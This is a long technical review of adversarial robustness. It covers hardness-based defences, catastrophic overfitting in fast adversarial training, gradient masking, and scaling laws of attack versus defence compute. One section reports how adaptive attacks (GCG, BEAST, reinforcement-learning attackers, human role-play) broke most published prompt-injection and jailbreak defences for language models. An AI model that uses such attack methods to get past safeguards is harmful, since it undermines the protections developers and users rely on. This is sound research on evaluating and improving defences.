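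Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that bounded attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones against some efficiently trained model, on data that can be generated efficiently. One can then train the model, draw a fresh input, and translate "is there a nearby input with the wrong label?" into a logical formula. The formula is satisfiable whenever a successful attack exists, but efficient methods find a satisfying assignment noticeably less often than one exists. Many such formulas can be combined into larger formulas that are almost always satisfiable but that no efficient method can solve with more than a negligible chance. Protection based on computational hardness therefore requires problems in NP that are hard on average. The NP-completeness of exact attack isn't enough, because it concerns only the worst case.

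### Where efficient attacks exist

For some data, hardness gives the defender no such protection. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that a polynomial-time attack succeeds against every classifier under three assumptions:

- The $n$ components of an input are statistically independent of one another.
- The size of a change is the number of components that differ, known as the Hamming distance.
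- The classifier already makes some errors on ordinary inputs, at a rate of at least $\mu$.

The attacker goes through the components in order. At each one, it estimates the chance that the input would end up misclassified if the remaining components were filled in at random, by sampling many random completions and counting the errors. If some value of the current component would raise this chance by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ or more, the attacker switches to that value. If the existing value would lower the chance by that much, the attacker replaces it with one that doesn't lower it noticeably. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the component unchanged.

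The chance starts at $\mu$ and has to end at either 0 or 1, since by then every component is fixed. Each replacement gains about $1/\sqrt{n}$ or avoids a loss of that size, so the attacker needs on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them. The components left alone move the chance only in small steps that don't tend downwards, and these are unlikely to add up to a fall all the way to 0. To reach an error rate of $\rho$, the average number of changes is at most

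$$b = \frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln \frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

For an input with a million components, the formula gives about 46,000 changes, or 4.6% of the input, to raise the error rate from 10% to 99%. If the initial error rate is 1%, the figure rises to 46% of the input. For an input with 784 components and a 10% initial error rate, the formula gives about 1,290 changes, which is more than the number of components, so the bound is uninformative at that size. The bound is strong only for very large inputs and fairly inaccurate models, although an actual attack may need fewer changes.

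The result assumes that the components are independent, so it doesn't contradict the signature construction, where the signature depends on the picture it signs. Real data also violates this assumption, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and a word depends heavily on the words around it. The attack also requires the correct label of every random completion, which real attackers often don't know. Computational hardness can evidently protect a model on some tasks but not others, and neither theorem covers photographs or ordinary text.

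### How much more computing the stronger side needs

Polynomial time is a coarse measure of an attacker's strength. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) count circuit gates instead and derive a rule of thumb for classification tasks. If an attacker has a computing budget of $T$, a defender with a budget of about $T^2$ can build a defence, whenever one exists under their assumptions. By this rule, about $10^{24}$ operations are enough to defend against an attacker with $10^{12}$.

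Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove a sharper version. In their game, the attacker may send any inputs, and succeeds if the defender answers badly and cannot tell the inputs from ordinary ones. For any size $S$ and any classification task that is not too hard to learn, there is a single attack of size about $S$ that fools every defender much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, or a defence of size about $S$ that holds against every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, or both.

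The proof treats all small attackers and all small defenders as moves in a game. One side must have a good random mixture of moves, and a mixture of fairly few moves is nearly as good and fits into a circuit of size about $S$. Unlike adversarial training, the proof covers every method within the size limit. But it shows only that a good circuit exists, without giving the developer a practical way to find it, and the guaranteed defence can be weak. With one choice of constants, the theorem guarantees only that the model's error rate on attacked inputs is at most 25%, or that the defender flags attacked and ordinary inputs at rates that differ by 0.005 percentage points.

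The proof also requires each input to have one correct label, because the defence treats disagreement between two classifiers as a sign of error. When a model generates text, two different answers may both be right. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task for which neither the universal attack nor a fixed robust model exists just below the quadratic gap. A defender can still succeed in that case by doing extra computation after seeing the input.

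Cryptography can help the attacker as well as the defender. In another of their tasks, an ordinary input contains a public encryption key, a visible bit and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a model can label ordinary inputs perfectly by reading the visible one. The attacker encrypts one random bit and displays another, chosen independently, so the visible bit is wrong half the time. The attacker, who did the encryption, knows the correct label, but no efficient defender can work it out or recognise the input as unusual.

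### Hard to learn or hard to attack

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why the classifiers of the time were all vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data is sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm.

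They give evidence against the second. If a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time could test every candidate against the worst allowed changes to the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so for $2^k$ candidates it is roughly proportional to $k$.

They also construct a task for which the third explanation is true, at least for a broad family of learning methods. These methods use the data only by querying averages, which they receive with a small error. The family includes stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. It also includes adversarial training with gradient descent, since each update averages a quantity computed separately from each example. The task is easy to learn without an attacker, and a classifier that withstands large changes exists. But any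 method in the family needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the input's dimension to learn a classifier that withstands even small changes.

In this task, hardness prevents the developer from finding a robust model, although one exists. The theorem does not imply that the resulting fragile model's failures are hard to find. In the signature construction, hardness hinders the attacker instead. Garg and colleagues show that both can happen at once by adding signatures to a task that is hard to learn robustly. No polynomial-time learner can then produce a model that withstands unbounded attackers, but a classifier that withstands bounded ones exists.

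So if a developer tries for years to train a robust model and fails, that is no reason to expect attackers to struggle. The failure may even mean that the model has many weaknesses for attackers to find.

### Hardness assumptions can fail

Every positive result for the defender in the constructions above assumes that some problem is hard, and researchers refuted or weakened several such assumptions in 2026. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved two long-standing conjectures. Their algorithms determine whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero in time $O(n^{1.9992})$ instead of roughly $n^2$, and find the shortest paths between all pairs of $n$ points in $O(n^{2.9995})$ instead of roughly $n^3$. The exponents change only slightly. For a million numbers, $n^2$ is only about 1.01 times $n^{1.9992}$. In December, Anthropic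 and OpenAI jointly reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

Another refutation concerns 3SAT, the problem behind the hardness proofs for exact attack. The exponential-time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved it in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows in proportion to $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it. For a million variables, the factor $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so the formula implies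 a substantial saving only for far larger problems. The running time is also far from polynomial, so the result does not disprove P ≠ NP.

The short signatures that Garg and colleagues use depend on the related assumption that some easily computed functions take exponential time to invert. The new algorithms don't necessarily refute this assumption, because a formula that describes such a function can have many more variables than the function has input bits.

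When one of these assumptions fails, cryptographers can switch to schemes based on different mathematics, such as those in the post-quantum standards. By contrast, no proof shows that attacking an adversarially trained model is at least as hard as solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, so a better search could defeat the model without refuting any conjecture.

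## How training against a weak search fails

The argument's first premise is that adversarial training corrects only the failures its inner search finds. Training may not correct even those, because it adjusts the parameters to lower the found loss, which is the worst-case loss minus the search gap. A change in the parameters can lower the found loss by lowering the worst-case loss or by widening the gap. If it only widens the gap, the failures remain and the search becomes worse at finding them.

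In the twenty-switch model, two of the three failures have slopes leading up to them, and the climbing search finds both. Training could correct those two failures. It could instead remove the slopes by lowering the loss to 0 on every input except the three that fail. The climbing search would then have nothing to follow and would almost certainly miss all three. The found loss would be 0 in both cases, but the first model would still fail on one input and the second on three.

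*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes this problem for training on the one-step attack. A flexible enough network can reach a very low loss on the images the attack finds, either because no nearby image causes a high loss or because the attack no longer finds the images that do. In experiments, attacks on the trained networks produced images that even undefended networks classified easily. The attack had become weaker, so the networks' success against it was weak evidence of robustness.

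### Catastrophic overfitting

Each step of projected gradient descent needs another gradient computation, so adversarial training with many steps takes several times as long as ordinary training. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is much faster, but networks trained on it often had no resistance to multi-step attacks. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that such a network can be fairly robust for a while and then lose all its robustness within a few epochs (passes through the training images), which they called catastrophic overfitting.

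The experiments used 18-layer classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel. The test attack ran for 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points.

| Inner search during training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the test attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, with training stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
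| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) followed a similar network through the collapse. At first, the one-step attack was nearly as strong as a multi-step attack, whose average loss was never more than 5% higher. Around epoch 23, accuracy against the multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Such networks score about that on ordinary images, so the one-step attack had almost no effect by then. A developer who tested only against the one-step attack used in training would have wrongly concluded that robustness had doubled.

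In the guarantee from the previous section, $e$ is what the training search finds and $d$ is how much more another attacker finds. Here $e$ fell greatly, but $d$ rose from 3.4 to 86.7 percentage points.

### How the one-step attack stops working

The one-step attack computes the gradient of the loss at the original image and treats it as constant throughout the allowed region. If the gradient is constant there, the attack is exact. Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked this by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random allowed point nearby. Their measure, gradient alignment, is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse.

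A single pixel is enough to illustrate the problem. Suppose its value may change by up to 8 in either direction, and the loss rises steadily from 0.1 at −8 to 0.9 at +8. The one-step attack moves to +8 and finds 0.9. There are two ways to lower that number:

- **Flatten the line**, so that the loss runs only from 0.12 to 0.28. The attack then finds 0.28, which is the true worst case.
- **Put a tiny dent in the line at 0**, so that the slope there points the other way. The attack then moves to −8 and finds 0.1, but the loss at +8 is still 0.9.

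Training on the loss the search finds favours the dent, because that loss is lower with the dent. A search that starts at a random point and takes ten steps of size 2 would still almost always reach +8.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, so slight noise in the image switched many ReLUs on and changed the gradient. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. They couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

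Robustness may collapse even if the collapse does little to lower the training loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a copy of a network every 100 parameter updates. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the parameters, and the network with these averaged parameters stayed robust throughout. Pan then gradually changed the parameters from those of the averaged network to those of the collapsed one. Robustness fell by 69% to 77% along the way, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the end.

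This evidence suggests that the parameters can drift into the collapsed state because the training loss hardly changes, so nothing pulls them back. But the jump in one-step accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw suggests that training rewards the collapse to some extent. Pan's training used label smoothing, which keeps the loss well above zero even when the network is right and confident, so a large change in accuracy may have shown up as a small change in loss. Either way, the problem can't be detected from the found loss.

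Researchers still explain the cause in different ways. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network loses features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as a backdoor triggered by the training attack's changes. Both accounts may be compatible with the loss of gradient alignment, which describes how the attack fails more than why the network changes.

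### Repairs

Wong and colleagues fixed one-step training by starting the attack from a random allowed point. With a step of 10, this came within five percentage points of seven-step training in less than a fifth of the time. They thought the variety helped. An attack that starts from the original image normally changes every pixel by the full 8, so the network never trains on smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by training on a multi-step attack that also used only full-size changes. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the usual multi-step training, so variety was not the key. They argued that the random start helps because it makes the changes smaller, and the slope at one point is a better guide over short distances. For a limit $\varepsilon$ and a step $\alpha$ of at most $2\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

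$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

With a limit of 8, a step of 10 gives a perturbation of about 7.1. A step of 16 gives the full 8, and training with that step collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried a one-step attack with a step of 7 and no random start, which worked about as well as the attack with one (45.35% without the random start and 45.60% with it, both with early stopping).

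The random start only raises the limit at which training fails. When the limit rose from 8 to 10, accuracy under attack fell to 0% again. Training with two steps also collapsed, though at higher limits.

The paper's own repair, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. The penalty acts directly on the search gap by keeping the loss in a shape that the one-step attack can search. GradAlign prevented the collapse at every limit tested on CIFAR-10, up to 32, but training took about three times as long as with the one-step attack alone.

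Other repairs detect the collapse during training. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on a few training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against it dropped. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a method that instead switches to a multi-step attack until the network recovers. A decrease in the size of an attack's changes to the images can also signal the collapse. In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020), a two-step attack fooled the network only 16% of the time, but its changes became noticeably smaller as the collapse began.

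Pan's fix resets the parameters to their running average whenever accuracy against a ten-step attack drops by more than 8 points. It works only if the average is still robust, which it isn't in plain one-step training. With a modified one-step method, two of four runs collapsed without the resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Pan acknowledges that four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

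Whether monitoring detects a collapse in robustness also depends on the search it uses. Pan found that a collapsed network kept 86% accuracy against a three-step attack, although a ten-step attack broke it. In another run, even the ten-step check still gave high scores while robustness on the test images disappeared.

### Telling real robustness from a defeated search

Exact verification can show whether a small network is robust or the attack simply missed its failures. Wong and colleagues trained two digit classifiers, one with the random-start one-step attack and one with a 40-step attack. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, they used a verifier to prove that 96.8% of test digits were safe for the one-step network and 96.7% for the other. The one-step network's accuracy under projected gradient descent was 97.53%, so that attack missed failures on at most about 0.7% of digits. A weak inner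 search can evidently produce real robustness. But verification was too slow for changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in training, and for networks trained on larger images.

With larger networks, a tester has to try a longer or different search. If that search finds many more failures, the gap was large. If it finds no new ones, the gap may be small, or both searches may be missing the same failures.

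Uesato and colleagues used a search that needs no gradients. It estimates which direction increases the loss by comparing the loss at pairs of points on either side of the current image, in many random directions, and averaging the differences. Because the points are some distance apart, small irregularities in the loss affect the estimate less. One defence compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which left gradient attacks with no gradient to follow, and this search reduced its accuracy from 15% to 0%. Another defence used a generative model to clean up images, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 10%.

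The same gradient-free search did not break a network trained with projected gradient descent. That network was 47% accurate against a gradient attack and 51% accurate against the gradient-free search. On only 0.2% of images, the gradient-free search succeeded after the gradient attack had failed. This is good evidence that multi-step training had lowered the worst-case loss, at least among the perturbations either search could find.

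Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. For each of these, they wrote an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. For instance, where an operation had no useful gradient, they substituted the gradient of a similar, smoother operation. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One of the two remaining defences, the multi-step adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its developers' claims.

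People designed most of these broken defences, whereas catastrophic overfitting happens as training changes the network's parameters. But the selection is similar, because a researcher who tries many designs and publishes one that survives the standard attacks may also be selecting for a wide search gap.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

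- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- An attacker who cannot see the model's parameters succeeds more often than one who can.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search misses.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit.
- Raising the limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate.

None of these signs could appear with an exact attack. Catastrophic overfitting can produce the last one. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes networks that resist one-step changes of the full allowed size but fail on smaller ones. The signs can reveal a poor search, but their absence doesn't show that a search is good. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover every case.

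### How much a stronger inner search helps

If these failures come from weak searches, a strong enough inner search would avoid them. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested how much the number of search steps matters. They trained otherwise identical classifiers on CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8, and tested them all with the same strong collection of attacks.

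| Steps in the inner search | Accuracy under attack | With extra training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 51.31% | 58.87% |

For training without the extra images, Gowal and colleagues report gains of 2.59 percentage points from 4 to 8 steps (their table implies 2.14), 0.75 from 8 to 10, and 0.51 from 10 to 16. Going by the table, each extra step adds about 0.5 points between 4 and 8 steps but less than 0.1 between 10 and 16. The gain from 10 to 16 steps is only about twice the standard deviation across repeated 10-step runs, which was 0.23.

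These diminishing returns show that a developer with this network and threat model gains little by extending the same search. Combined with the strong test attacks, they also make it unlikely that the 16-step network's score comes from a trick like the dent. Known attacks still make the network fail on almost half the images, so the diminishing returns don't show that it is close to robust. The main obstacle here is that training can't produce a network that handles such changes on new images, and a better search may not help with that.

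A flat curve also doesn't show that the search gap is small, because longer runs of the same search can keep missing the same failures, such as the isolated one in the twenty-switch model.

Training against a search with many steps can also go wrong. In one comparison, Gowal and colleagues kept the ten steps but had the search maximise a different measure of error, the margin between the correct label's score and the highest score of any wrong label. The resulting network scored higher than the standard network against a 40-step attack (54.72% to 53.87%) but lower against the stronger collection of attacks (48.79% to 50.80%). A large network trained with a variant called MART scored 71.08% against a 20-step attack and 60.63% against the stronger attacks. These gaps between weaker and stronger attacks are far smaller than in catastrophic overfitting, but they are large enough that testing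 with only the weaker attack can rank defences in the wrong order.

The reply is largely right for small pixel changes. A multi-step inner search avoids the total collapse at the usual limits on those changes, and the resulting networks have withstood years of attempts to push their accuracy below the stated figure. But how strong the search must be depends on the threat model and the training method, and developers have found out whether it was strong enough only by running a stronger attack on the finished network.

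### Defences for language models

Many defences for language models have faced only weak tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 of them. Some target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which users try to get content the developer has forbidden. The original tests found attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but those tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose searches with small budgets.

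Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks generated texts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next ones. Some used gradients, some trained an attacking language model with reinforcement learning, and some had a language model rewrite the most successful texts. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

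| Kind of defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ every case tested, Meta-SecAlign 96% |
| Added instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

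The percentages come from different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't show which defence is stronger. They also don't measure how much effort an attack takes, since the aim was to learn whether each defence could be broken at all. The original and adaptive tests differ in both method and search budget, so they don't show how much of the increase came from knowing the defence and how much from searching longer.

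Only the three defences in the first row are directly relevant to adversarial training of the protected model. For Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate was 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% with the adaptive search. Chen and colleagues measured a similar contrast. Training had lowered the found loss almost to zero, but attackers who kept searching still nearly always succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks prepared in advance or found by weak methods. They argue that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the search runs inside the training loop, against the current model, and then only for the kinds of attack it searches. But a search that adapts to the model can still be too weak or too narrow, and Data Sentinel is an example. Its developers trained its detector with a min-max objective, so that the attacks adapted as the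 detector improved, and reported almost no missed attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker still made the protected model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Strong searches are also harder to build for text than for images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that gradients are a poor guide to which words to substitute, that the space of possible texts is practically unlimited, and that "harmful output" has no precise formula to maximise. Automated attacks on image models had long outperformed people, but Rando and colleagues found that the best attacks on language models often came from human experts, who used role-play or long conversations that automated methods rarely produced. On a subset of the cases that Nasr and colleagues tested, their automated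 search succeeded on 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. Training against that automated search would have given a developer no examples of the attacks that only people found.

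## Attack compute against defence compute: the scaling studies

The argument's fourth premise is that later attackers may search harder than the inner search did. A developer can prepare for them by using more compute for adversarial training. Whether this works in the long run depends on how fast the compute needed for a successful attack rises with the compute used in training. If doubling the training compute also doubles the compute an attack needs, the developer can keep up with an attacker whose compute grows at the same rate, but if it adds only a few per cent, the developer falls behind.

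### Image classifiers

Between 2017 and 2023, the best accuracy of image classifiers under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71%, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Many of the best networks were very large and took a lot of compute to train. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted curves to estimate how much compute further gains would need, and found that extra compute helps less in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

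Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also varied the size of the network and the amount and quality of the training images. They used their fitted curves to choose an efficient combination and reached 74% accuracy under attack. The same curves predicted that accuracy would grow slowly from there and level off near 90%. After showing people the images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer clearly matched their labels. More defence compute cannot fix errors on such images, because they arise from a threat model that allows changes to the right answer.

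Both studies measured how much robustness to a standard set of attacks a developer gains by using more compute, but not how much more compute an attacker would then need.

### Experiments with both budgets

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied the compute for both attack and defence. Most of their experiments used Pythia, a family of language models that all had the same pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They turned these models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

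| Task | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive or negative? |
| Helpful | Which of two assistant conversations is more helpful? |
| Harmless | Which of two assistant conversations is more harmless? |
| PasswordMatch | Do two passwords match? |
| WordLength | Is the second word longer than the first? |
| StrongREJECT | The model writes a reply to a harmful request, which it should refuse |

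The first six are classification tasks, where a program can check whether an attack worked. StrongREJECT is the only task that involves writing, and a second language model judges the replies. An attack counts as a success only if the model answered correctly before the attack, so the attack success rate excludes ordinary mistakes.

All three attacks add text to the end of the input:

- RandomToken adds 10 random tokens, and tries again with new ones until the model fails or the budget runs out.
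- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also adds 10 tokens, but improves them step by step. In each iteration, it uses gradients to list promising replacements for single tokens, runs the model on 128 of them and keeps the best. It needs access to the model's parameters.
- BEAST builds up 25 tokens one at a time. It keeps the seven best partial texts, tries seven continuations of each, and keeps the best seven of the resulting 49.

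Adversarial training starts from a classifier that already does the task well, and each round has three steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples and add the results to a growing pool of attacked examples.
2. Draw 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest unattacked. Among the attacked ones, favour those that are recent or on which the model has a high loss.
3. Train on these examples and save a copy of the model.

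The inner search also gets stronger, from 8 iterations of GCG in the first round to 64 in the last. Howe and colleagues found that if the search strength stays fixed, the model hardly ever fails in later rounds, which leaves little for training to correct. They ran 60 rounds for the smallest model and 5 for the largest, so that training each model took a similar amount of compute.

### Size alone helps unreliably

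Before adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. A short GCG attack on the film reviews succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no visible difference. With Qwen2.5, larger models did better on Harmless but not on Spam.

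Robustness rose steadily with model size only on StrongREJECT. The models tested on it had already received safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the difference. The result may therefore reflect how well larger models learn from safety training more than size itself.

### Attack success rises smoothly with compute

More attack compute raised the success rate much more predictably, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line:

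$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b$$

Here $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the compute used to attack one input, divided by the model's pretraining compute. Multiplying the attack compute by some factor multiplies the odds of success, $\rho/(1-\rho)$, by that factor to the power $a$.

For GCG against the Qwen2.5 models, $a$ was mostly between 1 and 2. With $a = 1.5$, doubling the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.8. A success rate of 1% becomes 2.8%, and a success rate of 50% becomes 74%. On such a line there is no threshold below which an attack is hopeless. A model that resists 99% of attacks at one budget will resist fewer at the next, by an amount that a developer can estimate in advance. (The line is only a fit over the budgets tested, so it can't show what a much larger search would find.)

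If $a$ is lower for larger models, attackers gain less from extra compute against them. For each task, Howe and colleagues fitted a second line to show how $a$ changes with size:

| Task (GCG against Pythia) | Change in $a$ when the model is ten times larger | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.42 | 78% |
| Helpful | −0.33 | 80% |
| Harmless | −0.24 | 18% |
| Spam | −0.08 | 9% |
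| PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0% |
| WordLength | +0.07 | 2% |

Model size clearly mattered on two of the six tasks, and the choice of attack also mattered. On the spam task, the change was −0.46 for GCG against Qwen2.5 but +0.25 for BEAST, so larger models were better at limiting GCG but worse at limiting BEAST. All of these fits are for models without adversarial training, and they don't include defence compute.

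### What adversarial training achieves

Five rounds of adversarial training, which used little compute compared with pretraining, cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time at first. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

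Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute, because each round uses more on a larger model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured both effects using data released by Howe and colleagues, and registered the method publicly before looking at the results. The target was to reduce the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack on the spam task to 10% and keep it there at the next test, without losing more than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy. For a model with $N$ parameters, the compute needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The number of training examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$.

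A model ten times larger thus needed about 38% as many examples and four times as much compute. Pythia's pretraining compute grows tenfold for the same increase in size, so adversarial training's share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest that Canale included, with 2.6 billion parameters.

The exponents for the other tasks were also below 1, between 0.35 and 0.49, although the result for WordLength was too uncertain for Canale to draw a conclusion. The main weakness is that the training procedure changed with model size. Small models trained for more rounds against a search that strengthened more slowly, which probably overstated the compute they needed and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models did share one procedure, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive. There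 were also some signs that the compute needed rises faster at larger sizes, though this could be chance ($p = 0.06$).

### The offence-defence slope

To compare the two sides directly, Howe and colleagues took each saved copy of a model and worked out how much GCG compute an attacker would need for a 2% success rate. They plotted this against the adversarial-training compute spent up to that point, with both axes logarithmic. On such a graph, a straight line corresponds to

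$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where $D$ is the defence compute, $A$ is the attack compute needed per input, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $s$ is the slope of the line, called the offence-defence slope. Howe and colleagues do not give fitted values for it. They report that it was below 1 for every model size they studied.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. If the developer doubles the defence compute, the compute the attacker needs rises by a factor of $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$. To double the compute the attacker needs, the developer must use four times as much defence compute, because $4^{0.5} = 2$. The table compares this slope with others, also chosen for illustration.

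| Slope | Attacker's bill after the developer doubles spending | Extra spending needed to double the attacker's bill | Extra spending needed to raise it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 1.8 times | 6.8 times |

With a slope below 1, the attacker gains whenever both sides increase their compute by the same factor. The gain is small at first but adds up. After ten doublings, each side uses 1,024 times as much compute as before, but with a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only 32 times as much to keep the success rate at 2%. If $a$ stays at 1.5, the remaining factor of 32 raises the success rate to about 79%.

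The measured curves are rougher than this formula. The test set had 500 examples, so a 2% success rate means about ten successful attacks, and a few more or fewer would noticeably move a point. If 128 iterations weren't enough to reach 2%, the method can't estimate the compute needed to attack that copy of the model. The graph therefore leaves out the most robust models, and the slope may not hold beyond the plotted range.

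The slope might also be different with another inner search. Howe and colleagues point out that generating training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute. Methods that instead search for harmful changes to a model's internal activations use less. If they produce the same robustness, a developer gets more protection from the same amount of compute.

### What each side pays for

The graph compares the compute needed to attack one input with the compute needed to train a model once. Attacks took roughly a hundred-millionth to a millionth of pretraining compute, while training took roughly a ten-thousandth to a hundredth. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a member of the research team called this difference a big problem because a developer has to use orders of magnitude more compute than an attacker.

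Adversarial training is done once and helps defend the model against every later attack, while the attacker must spend compute on each new input. Suppose the training uses a thousandth of pretraining compute, and an attack on one input uses a ten-millionth and has a 2% chance of success. With as much compute as the training used, the attacker can attack 10,000 inputs and expect about 200 successes. An attacker who needs only one success, on any input, needs about 50 attempts on average, or a two-hundredth of the compute used for adversarial training. An attacker who needs to succeed on a particular input may fail, however many other inputs are available.

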